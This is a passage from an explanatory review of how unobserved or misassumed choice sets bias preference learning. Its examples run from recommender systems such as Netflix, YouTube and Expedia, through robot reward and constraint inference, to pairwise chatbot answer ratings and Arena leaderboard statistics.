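If everyone saw the same menu, 62.5 percent would choose a dog whether or not the menu included a fish. Offering a fish therefore doesn't make people want a dog, although it appears to.

If the site has a record of who is a cat person, it can correct this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each person's count by their chance of seeing the menu they saw. Cat people had a three in four chance of seeing the short menu, so each counts as 4/3. Dog people had a one in four chance, so each counts as 4. The 75 cat people and 225 dog people who chose a dog from the short menu therefore count as 100 and 900. Together they make up 1,000 of a weighted total of 1,600, or 62.5 percent. The same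 calculation for the long menu also gives 62.5 percent.

Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of this problem in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Researchers often use these surveys to test models in which the menu itself changes what people want, and such a model fit much better than a plain logit. But once the models included respondents' personal characteristics, allowing for an effect of the menu no longer improved the fit significantly (*p* = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping). The menus depended on those characteristics because the people who prepared the data had listed driving as an option only for respondents with a licence and a car in the household, and walking only for those who lived within four miles of their destination.

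In hotel searches on Expedia, Tomlinson and colleagues estimated how likely each set of hotels was to be shown, using details such as the number of adults and children. Weighting the choices by these chances greatly reduced the apparent dislike of high prices. They suggest that Expedia was already showing people the kind of hotels they wanted, so the main remaining difference was price. If someone wants four stars near the beach and sees only such hotels, she may well take the cheapest, but this doesn't mean she would prefer a cheaper hotel by the motorway. The explanation is plausible, but nobody showed these customers random hotels to check it.

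Each of the possible corrections depends on a different assumption:

| Correction | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Weight choices by the inverse chance of the menu | The recorded characteristics explain who saw which menu, and everyone had some chance of seeing each menu |
| Include personal characteristics in the choice model | The recorded characteristics capture people's tastes, and the model has the right form |
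| Do both | Either set of assumptions holds, though the estimates are noisier |
| Group people by the menus they saw | People with similar menus have similar tastes |

The last correction needs no personal data. For an online shop that recorded only what customers viewed and bought, the researchers grouped customers by the items they had viewed and fitted a separate logit to each group. This method described purchases better than using random groups did, and better than a model that estimated differences in taste from purchases alone. But it can make predictions only for customers already in the data.

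A platform's operator is well placed to use the first correction because it knows what information its algorithm used. However, the correction also requires the algorithm to sometimes vary what it shows to people of the same kind.

### How much recommendations change what people watch

Operators often count how much activity passes through their recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for Netflix at about 80 percent of viewing hours. Such counts don't show what people would have done without the recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. If she would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation saved her some typing but didn't cause her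 to visit the hat's page.

Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, report an experiment with 8.5 million subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made over 60 days. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 percent. A separate model cited in the paper estimates that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people watch something by 4 percent. These effects are all far below 80 percent, though neither comparison measures what would happen with no recommendations.

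The improved recommender also spread viewing more widely. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chaney and colleagues, who measured the overlap between pairs of users. The Netflix experiment also compares an older recommender with a newer one, not a system inside a feedback loop with one outside it. The gains went to moderately popular titles. The least popular half hardly gained, which Aridor and colleagues attribute to small audiences and too little data. Some of those titles may be in the same position as video B.

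On YouTube, the main worry has been that recommendations lead people to extreme political videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested this with bots that copied the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed recommendations. Of these three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

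The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bots that copied the real person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

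This is good evidence that, in early 2023, following YouTube's recommendations alone didn't lead heavy viewers of far-right videos to more extreme ones. It is weaker evidence about what these people would have watched without a recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between the real person's viewing and the bot's as the person's own preference, but the real person had also seen recommendations and presumably clicked on some. The study measured only how partisan the videos were, so it can't show whether recommendations made people watch more.

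The clearest field evidence of the loop comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studied a sleep campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform gave these clips a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly selected tenth of users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

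In a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75 percent higher than in the control group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. The boosted group's recommendations had also come to include more videos about games, anime and sport, and the categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already watched.

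Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. The campaign made the system show them more, and it learned from their response. The researchers can't rule out that the clips made people more attached to the platform, although viewing of live streams, which the campaign didn't affect, stayed the same. They also couldn't observe the algorithm's training, so they used its later recommendations to infer what it had learned. The effect is surprisingly large, since only 18 percent of the boosted group saw a clip, compared with 2 percent of the control group. A single clip of under thirty seconds would have had to nearly double late-night use among the people who saw one because of the boost.

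### Exploring and logging

The campaign was an accidental form of exploration, the practice of showing people items they aren't predicted to choose and learning from the result. Exploration gives video B another chance, but some of the videos it tries will be bad. Suppose a site's usual videos get clicks from 10 percent of viewers. Measuring a new video's rate to within about two percentage points takes roughly 900 showings. If the new video's true rate is 8 percent, the site gets 18 fewer clicks than it would have from a usual video. If the rate is 2 percent, it gets 72 fewer, though it could stop early once the video was clearly doing badly. Testing 10,000 new videos this way would take nine million showings.

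Lost clicks are also a poor measure of the harm to users, because users may find one video mildly dull and another upsetting. The sleep campaign doesn't settle how great this harm is, since Luo and colleagues measured use and didn't ask users whether they were glad to be awake at 4 a.m., though they describe the later recommendations as better matched to users.

Logging everything users are shown places no direct burden on them, and Chaney and colleagues recommend that operators at least keep a record of the recommender alongside people's behaviour. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) point out in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* that, given a rule for how people choose, a record of the alternatives can help show whether someone picked a film because she liked it or because the others were worse.

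Predictions depend on the rule assumed to turn preferences into choices. In one of Krause and Oosterhuis's examples, a person picks film A 88.1 percent of the time and film B 11.9 percent. When a third film is added and takes 24.5 percent of choices, B's share falls to 9.0 percent under the logit model, but to 5.3 percent under another model in which weak options lose proportionally more. They therefore estimate the rule from the data along with people's preferences. On synthetic data, this worked reliably under several different rules, while the older models did well only when the rule they assumed was the true one. The new method still assumes that the random part of each option's appeal is independent of the others, so it doesn't solve the problem of the red and blue buses. It also can't learn anything new about B from a site that shows only A, even with a perfect log.

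### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media feeds learn mostly from implicit feedback, which is behaviour the system treats as a judgement even though the user didn't mean it as one. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. But people may reply to a post because it made them angry, even if they want to see fewer like it.

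*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

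Overall, users liked the algorithm's posts slightly better than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less, by 0.18. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological list. For political posts, then, a system that measures preference by time spent would move further from what users say they want.

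The researchers also ranked the roughly twenty posts by each user's own answers and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people who say they want less hostility may mean less hostility towards their own side.

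Survey answers aren't a perfect guide to preference either. Users may give the answer that sounds respectable, or get tired after rating twenty posts. Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, but they couldn't rule out fatigue. Their participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. On a real platform, few people answer such questions, so an operator would have to predict most users' answers from their behaviour.

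On Netflix, behaviour and ratings also diverged a little. The improved recommender led people to give 0.57 percent more positive ratings in total, but the share of plays they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people were playing extra titles they liked less than their usual ones. Whether the new recommender looks like an improvement therefore depends on whether the operator measures the total or the share.

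Asking people directly doesn't remove the feedback loop, because they can rate only what they see. About half the posts in the Twitter study were included because the algorithm had predicted engagement. The rest came from accounts users followed, some of which they had probably discovered through the algorithm. A user might have welcomed a polite post from the other side, but if the study showed her none, her answers couldn't reveal that. To find out, the platform would have to show her some posts its algorithm would normally leave out and ask about those too.

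## Robots: inferring goals when the assumed options are wrong

The operator of a recommender system can log the options it shows each person, but a robot that learns by watching someone carry a cup across a kitchen has no record of the other ways the person could have carried it. Its designers have to assume a choice set, and if they assume the wrong one, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

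Researchers call this kind of learning reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning. The reward is a score for each outcome, and the robot looks for the scores that best explain what the person did. The usual assumption is that the person picked nearly the best option in some set *C*. If $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward that a person with values $\theta$ gets from option *c*, the chance of picking *c* is

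$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

This is the logit choice model, and a higher $\beta$ means the person more reliably picks the best option. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$, multiplies it by this formula, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The options that the person didn't take appear only in the denominator. Adding an option that someone with values $\theta$ would love makes the denominator larger, so $\theta$ becomes a worse explanation of what the person did. That is reasonable only if the person could have taken the option.

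### A spilled cup of coffee

In *I Know What You Meant* (2020), Jonnavittula and Losey describe someone using a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The user wants to keep the cup upright but can't control the arm well enough and spills most of the coffee.

Suppose the user can deliver either a quarter-full cup or an empty one, and delivers the quarter-full cup. The robot considers two goals equally likely, keeping the coffee in and pouring it out. For someone who wants to keep it in, an empty cup has a weight of 1, a quarter-full cup 2 and a full cup 16. For someone who wants to pour it out, the weights are 16, 8 and 1.

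With the correct options, the chance of a quarter-full cup is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3, if the user wants to keep the coffee in, and 8/(8 + 16), or 1/3, if the user wants to pour it out. The robot therefore assigns the correct goal a probability of 67 percent. If the robot wrongly assumes that the user could also have delivered a full cup, the chances become 2/19 and 8/25, and the probability it gives the correct goal falls to 25 percent. The table shows this probability for several assumed choice sets.

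| Options the robot assumes | After one demonstration | After three identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-full, empty (correct) | 67% | 89% |
| Full, quarter-full, empty | 25% | 3% |
| Full, quarter-full | 11% | 0.2% |
| Quarter-full only | 50% | 50% |

When the robot wrongly includes the full cup, more demonstrations make it more certain of the wrong goal.

### Five kinds of wrong choice set

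People can also overlook an available option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They sort such errors by how the robot's assumed set overlaps with the person's real one, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. They leave out cases where the person chooses an option outside the assumed set, because that choice would show the robot's assumptions to be wrong.

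To compare the errors, the researchers simulated people and robots in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some containing lava. Each route started in one corner and could take up to 35 steps, and reaching the goal in the opposite corner was worth 2 points. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own choice set, and the robot had to infer from it how much the person minded lava and extra steps. The researchers measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by planning with the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help. They also checked whether the wrong set made the robot more or less certain than it should have been.

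| Class | Robot's assumed options | Could the person take the best option? | Average regret | Robot's typical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | All of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Some of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | All of the person's options, plus others | No | 0.228 | Too low |
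| B3 | Some of the person's options, plus others | No | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to the robot's performance. The severe failures came when the robot's assumed set included a better option that the person didn't have and left out worse ones that they did. In one example, the person had two long routes through lava and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared this route only with shorter ones that crossed less lava, and inferred that the person wanted both lava and a long walk. Keeping the person's worse options in the set gives some protection, because the robot can then use the fact that the person avoided them. In the coffee example, leaving out the empty cup cuts the probability of the correct goal from 25 to 11 percent.

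The average regret of 2.059 depends heavily on a few extreme results. Each class had 24 trials, and the worst trial's regret of 24.7 is half of the total. The direction of the effect is easy to explain, but its size could be very different elsewhere.

The first two classes have exactly opposite results because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero if every such swap is equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set. But if a designer's robots always assume too many options, their errors won't cancel out.

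The researchers drew most of these choice sets at random, but they also tested one plausible human bias in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and did not reach the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the best route, and this assumption led to a regret of 0.666.

### Too many options or too few

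Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because the robot is then less likely to leave out the person's worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one, based on the worst case for a person who always picks the best available option. If the robot's set is too large, it may contain something the person would have liked better but couldn't choose, and the robot will then rule out the person's true goal. A set that is too small never rules out the true goal. At worst, it contains only what the person did, and the robot learns nothing.

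A robot can't wait for people to demonstrate everything they can do, because people are trying to show it what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly reliable user who could either tilt the cup or flip it over has at most a 29 percent chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead generates alternatives by adding small errors to the user's movements, using fewer joystick commands, or holding each command for longer.

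They tested this with ten students, who used a simple joystick to teach a seven-jointed arm three tasks. The robot inferred the students' goals more accurately than either a robot that assumed they could make any movement or one that considered only small errors, and the students preferred it. But the researchers had designed every task so that people couldn't do what they wanted. If a skilled user deliberately tilts a cup to pour out a little coffee, clumsier versions of the movement may spill more, and the robot could wrongly infer that she wanted to keep the cup upright.

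The two recommendations suit different situations. In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, extra options did little harm when the person could take the best one, but the average regret of −0.04 is too close to zero to show that they helped. Extra options did more harm when the best one was out of reach, as it was for Jonnavittula and Losey's students. Similarly, in Crawford and colleagues' simulations, assuming that missing products were available biased the estimates of shoppers' tastes. A designer who doesn't know what users can do therefore has good reason to start with a small set of options, especially if a robot that pursues the wrong goal would be worse than one that needs more teaching.

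The studies also reached opposite conclusions about which error makes a robot overconfident. Freedman and colleagues found that assuming too few options usually did, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey proved that assuming too many does. The proof assumes that people choose perfectly. When people make mistakes, an extra option can have either effect. If the coffee user could also have delivered a half-full cup, with a weight of 4 under both goals, delivering a quarter-full cup would be equally likely under each goal. The probability of the correct goal would fall from 67 to 50 percent, so a robot that left out the half-full cup would be too confident. But removing options doesn't always raise confidence, because a robot that assumes the person had only one option learns nothing from the choice.

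### Inferring what is off limits

If the robot already knows the goal, it can use the same formula to infer which options were missing. Someone who wants to keep the coffee in the cup delivers a quarter-full cup with probability 2/19 if a full one was possible and 2/3 if it wasn't. A single such delivery is therefore about six times more likely if a full cup was impossible.

Removing the empty cup as well fits even better, because it makes the demonstration certain. In general, the explanation that best fits what people did is that everything else was forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) introduced a way to limit this by adding one restriction at a time. Each new restriction is the one that rules out the most behaviour the robot would otherwise expect, without ruling out anything the robot has seen. The method stops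 when another restriction would hardly improve the fit.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They divided the floor into one-foot squares. The method correctly detected the obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three clear squares. The method can also miss real restrictions. If nobody would want to go to a forbidden square anyway, their staying away is hardly evidence that it's forbidden. And if one person steps on a forbidden square by mistake, the method can't mark it.

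*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the constraint a robot learns is actually the set of situations from which failure is unavoidable, such as driving too fast towards a wall to stop in time. This set is called a backward reachable tube. A robot that learns it from a heavy lorry would be too cautious in a car with better brakes, because the car could stop in some situations where the lorry could not.

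### When both the goal and the limits are unknown

Someone may avoid part of a room because it is blocked or because they dislike it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods for learning constraints generally assume the rewards are known, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under standard assumptions, a person who faces a limit behaves exactly like someone with a different reward and no limit.

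The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose a courier would take a toll road on three trips out of four, but takes it on only half because her employer won't pay for more. A robot that doesn't know about this limit could infer that she dislikes tolls just enough to lower her odds of taking the road from 3:1 to 1:1. In another city, the toll road saves more time, and without a limit she would take it on nine trips out of ten. The same dislike would lower the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, so the robot would take the toll road on 75 percent of trips and exceed the employer's limit.

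A robot can exceed the limit even in the first city. If the courier optimises perfectly, a reward can explain her even split between the roads only if it makes both roads equally good. A robot that maximises this reward could take the toll road every time. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary reward inference can fail this way, and that sometimes no single penalty can represent a limit shared by several tasks.

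### Watching people in more than one setting

Even without any limits, one setting may not reveal what someone wants. A person who always walks to the kitchen may like the kitchen or may want the coffee in it, and moving the coffee would help show which. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner who can design the settings needs only a few to learn the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different settings are typically enough to determine the reward, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. The proof assumes the person has the same reward in both.

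Changing people's limits while their goals stay the same helps separate rewards from limits. Scobee and Sastry did this by first learning the reward from people crossing an empty floor, then using it to detect the obstacle. A designer could give the coffee user a better joystick. If the cup then arrives full, the earlier spills came from the limits of the old joystick.

Changing the task can also help. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a kitchen where nobody should break plates, whatever they are doing. A robot that watched only someone making toast might conclude that the sink is forbidden, but watching someone else wash up would correct this. The method requires a known reward for each task. Recovering the exact constraint could also take many different experts, since the proof uses as many as there are combinations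 of situation and action. A grid of 25 squares with five possible moves would need 125 experts, all of whom would do better without the constraint.

Lindner and colleagues avoid the need for known rewards by treating only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe. If one courier takes the toll road on 20 percent of trips and another on 50 percent, any share in between must also be within the budget. The demonstrations don't show whether 60 percent is allowed, so the robot stays at or below 50. This guarantees safety if every demonstration was safe, but the robot may miss much better options that nobody demonstrated.

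### Recent methods

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to jointly learn people's different preferences and their shared limits. Their method groups demonstrations by similar preferences, then looks for restrictions that explain all the groups. On a small simulated grid, its average squared error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. But most of this improvement doesn't come from modelling different preferences. In a separate test with two kinds of simulated expert, the error was 0.023 when the method modelled both kinds and 0.027 when it assumed that everyone wanted the same thing, a difference well within the variation between runs. The method also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because nobody had visited them.

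*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) infers unknown constraints from higher-reward routes that an expert didn't take. The method first learns from safe demonstrations how the robot's actions affect its movement. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions in simulation and keeps the resulting routes that would have produced a higher reward. If the expert chose the best permitted route, these alternatives must violate a constraint somewhere.

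In four simulated mazes, robots using this method spent 4 to 9 percent of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 percent for an earlier method that also learned from possibly unsafe behaviour. In five simulated robot tasks, it reduced violations by 35 to 97 percent. The main method still needs a known reward, however. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) has the same limitation. The main method also assumes that the expert considered the better routes. Given the peanut shopper's choice and her preference for cheap peanuts, it would infer that the cheaper packet was forbidden.

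Other recent work has the robot ask for more information. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot can't tell from a demonstration whether the user doesn't mind how close it gets to a laptop or just wasn't thinking about the laptop. The robot identifies ambiguous features like this distance and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses spoken or written instructions to narrow down which parts of a demonstration matter.

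A robot can also show someone two movements and ask which is better. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, except in special cases, comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations can, because people can rank poor movements that they would never demonstrate. Comparisons also let people judge movements they can't perform. The coffee user could choose a full cup over a quarter-full one without steering the arm, and the robot would know exactly which two options she had.

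## Rating chatbot answers: choosing between two drafts

When a person picks the better of two chatbot answers, the observer knows both options, whereas the observer didn't know all the options when someone steered a robot arm. But the model in training or one of its rivals usually wrote both drafts, so if neither contains what the person needed, the observer can't learn what that was from the pick.

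### Better but not necessarily good

A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two drafts' scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that 73 percent of people will pick the first draft, and so do scores of −3 and −4. Adding the same number to both scores changes no prediction, even if that number varies from request to request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Vending machine sales have the same ambiguity when nobody counts the people who left without buying.

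Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, resolve it by letting people reject both drafts. They fix the score of rejection at 0, so the chance of picking draft *i* becomes

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The two pairs of scores now make very different predictions:

| Scores | Pick the first | Pick the second | Reject both | First draft's share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
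| 2 and 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 73% |
| −3 and −4 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% | 73% |

A score above 0 means that people would, on average, rather have the draft than nothing.

This matters when a system writes several drafts and returns the one with the highest score. If all of them are bad, it returns the least bad. More drafts also make it more likely that the reward model will overrate one. Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model meant to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. On 1,000 openings, the number of bad continuations that the reward model accepted rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with the best of 32, even though average quality improved. Checking after 16 drafts and again after 32, with a stricter threshold than 0, reduced the number to 63 and barely lowered average quality.

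The researchers simulated the choices in this experiment with the same formula that the reward model assumes, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true quality. Real raters may reject drafts less predictably. At least one public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, let raters label a pair "neither response is valid". According to Rho and Lee, its developers used the label only to decide which comparisons to throw away.

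### Ties and double rejections

The largest public record of such choices comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, which reports more than 82 million votes (Arena, 2026). A visitor writes a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7 percent and "both are bad" 17.0 percent, so in more than a third of cases a forced choice would have recorded a preference the voter didn't express.

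One common way to model ties, the Rao-Kupper model, assumes that a draft must be better by some margin *α* before it wins:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B - \alpha)}}$$

If A's score is 1 higher than B's and *α* is 0.5, A wins 62 percent of the time, B wins 18 percent, and the rest are ties. If people have to choose, and pick at random when they would have called a tie, A wins 72 percent of the time, so the estimated difference in scores is 0.94 instead of 1. That error is small, but with *α* = 1.5 more than half of the comparisons are ties, and the estimated difference falls to 0.62. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) gives the general argument that forced choices distort the estimated strength of preference. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, an older Arena practice, has the same effect on average.

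A "both are bad" vote needs different treatment because it depends on the absolute level of the scores. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) adds an imaginary bad model with a score of zero, so two real models with low scores are more likely to get this vote. This gives the scores a fixed zero, as Rho and Lee's option to reject does. But the vote doesn't show which answer was worse, so a site that offers only these four buttons loses some information about the ranking.

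The standard below which voters call both answers bad can also shift. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions that their developers had promised not to update. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

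The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more as other models improved. Votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. People may also have asked harder questions. The log contains no text, but it includes difficulty tags, and the rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy English requests. I don't expect unrecorded difficulty to account for all of that.

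A developer who trained on rejections from both years would therefore mix two standards. Chen and colleagues show that unchanged models can serve as a reference. They estimated how harsh ratings were each month from other models' pairs, and subtracting that estimate reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### Length, layout and order

Raters can also prefer an answer for how it looks. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges of deliberately flawed answers rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models also favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biasing less than 1 percent of the data was enough to give a reward model a significant bias.

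Evaluation sites try to remove these effects by adding terms to the logit. Suppose model A's answers beat model B's 60 percent of the time but are 200 words longer. A 60 percent win rate corresponds to a logit of 0.41. If the extra words account for 0.30 of that, 0.11 is left, and A would win about 53 percent of comparisons at equal length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted in this way for length and for formatting such as headings and lists, and the ranking of models changed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival site that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

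The votes can separate length from quality only if each model's answers vary in length, just as a hotel's position can be separated from its appeal only if the position changes. Even then, the variation isn't random, because a model may write more when it knows more. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the adjustment to emojis and tone, acknowledges the same problem with tone, because cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

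It is also unclear how much of the effect an analyst should remove. The order of two drafts is a frame, since it makes neither more useful. Length may be part of what the person wants, because a longer answer can contain the step she was missing, but she could cast the same vote because she took length as a sign of care without reading to the end.

Arena has tried to measure factual accuracy directly, since voters can't always see it. For an optional ranking introduced in July 2026, an automated system checked more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In ordinary text conversations, 87 percent of the claims were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate, so Arena gives accuracy a weight of 25 percent in the new ranking and votes the rest. Voters may well care about accuracy but miss errors, because few can check ten claims before clicking.

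The order of the answers matters too. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly selected models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a bias towards the answer on the left and a correction for it, but doesn't give the size of the bias. If each model appears equally often on both sides, the bias favours no model overall, though it makes the models look slightly more alike. Arena also discards these comparisons when the user skips the vote, so the data again lack an outside option.

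### Near-duplicate drafts

The logit's assumption about irrelevant alternatives is unlikely to cause trouble when there are only two drafts, but it can fail badly when people choose from a longer list. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine that 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 percent prefer another. If a list contains two near-identical answers of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular answer gets 30 percent of the choices and the third gets 40. A logit fitted to these choices scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If people had compared one answer of each kind, the popular kind would have scored higher by 0.41.

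The researchers reproduced this with real drafts. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers were usually shorter. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent, and it chose GPT-4's drafts about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs correctly predicted about 70 percent of the choices in new pairs. When each training list contained three GPT-4 drafts and one GPT-3.5 draft, accuracy fell below 50 percent because the three similar drafts split the majority's choices.

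Xu and colleagues call this a perverse incentive. The more often a model already writes the kind of answer people like, the more those answers split the votes, and training can then push the model away from them. They suggest turning each choice from a list into several pairs, though they expect this may have its own flaws. Pairs don't help in the 60–40 example if the analyst simply counts the chosen draft as beating each of the others, because the less popular answer still beats each popular one by 40 to 30. Asking people to rank all three drafts would help, because 60 percent would put both popular answers above the third.

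Even a dataset of pairs only can give a result that depends on which pairs it contains. Suppose 55 percent of people rank three answers B, R, G, another 35 percent rank them R, G, B, and the remaining 10 percent rank them G, R, B. B beats R by 55 to 45, but R beats G by 90 to 10, while B beats G by only 55 to 45. With 100 comparisons of each pair, R wins 135 times and B 110 times, so the logit puts R first. If people compare B with R ten times as often as the other pairs, B comes first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. With two options, the trained model almost always gave the majority's favourite, but after the researchers added a third, it almost always gave the other of the original two.

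### Which models a leaderboard compares

Arena's operators decide which models to compare, and they have shown some more often than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3 percent. LMArena, the operator, says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

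If the logit describes the votes correctly, a model that appears less often only gets a less precise score. If it doesn't, as with B, R and G, the schedule can change the ranking. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes reweighting the votes so that scores don't depend on how often models appear. But the ranking can still depend on which models are in the pool. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing without an announcement, compared with 47 that the site listed as retired. Arena now keeps a public list.

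Companies could also test several versions privately and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4. Chance alone makes the best of many scores too high. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

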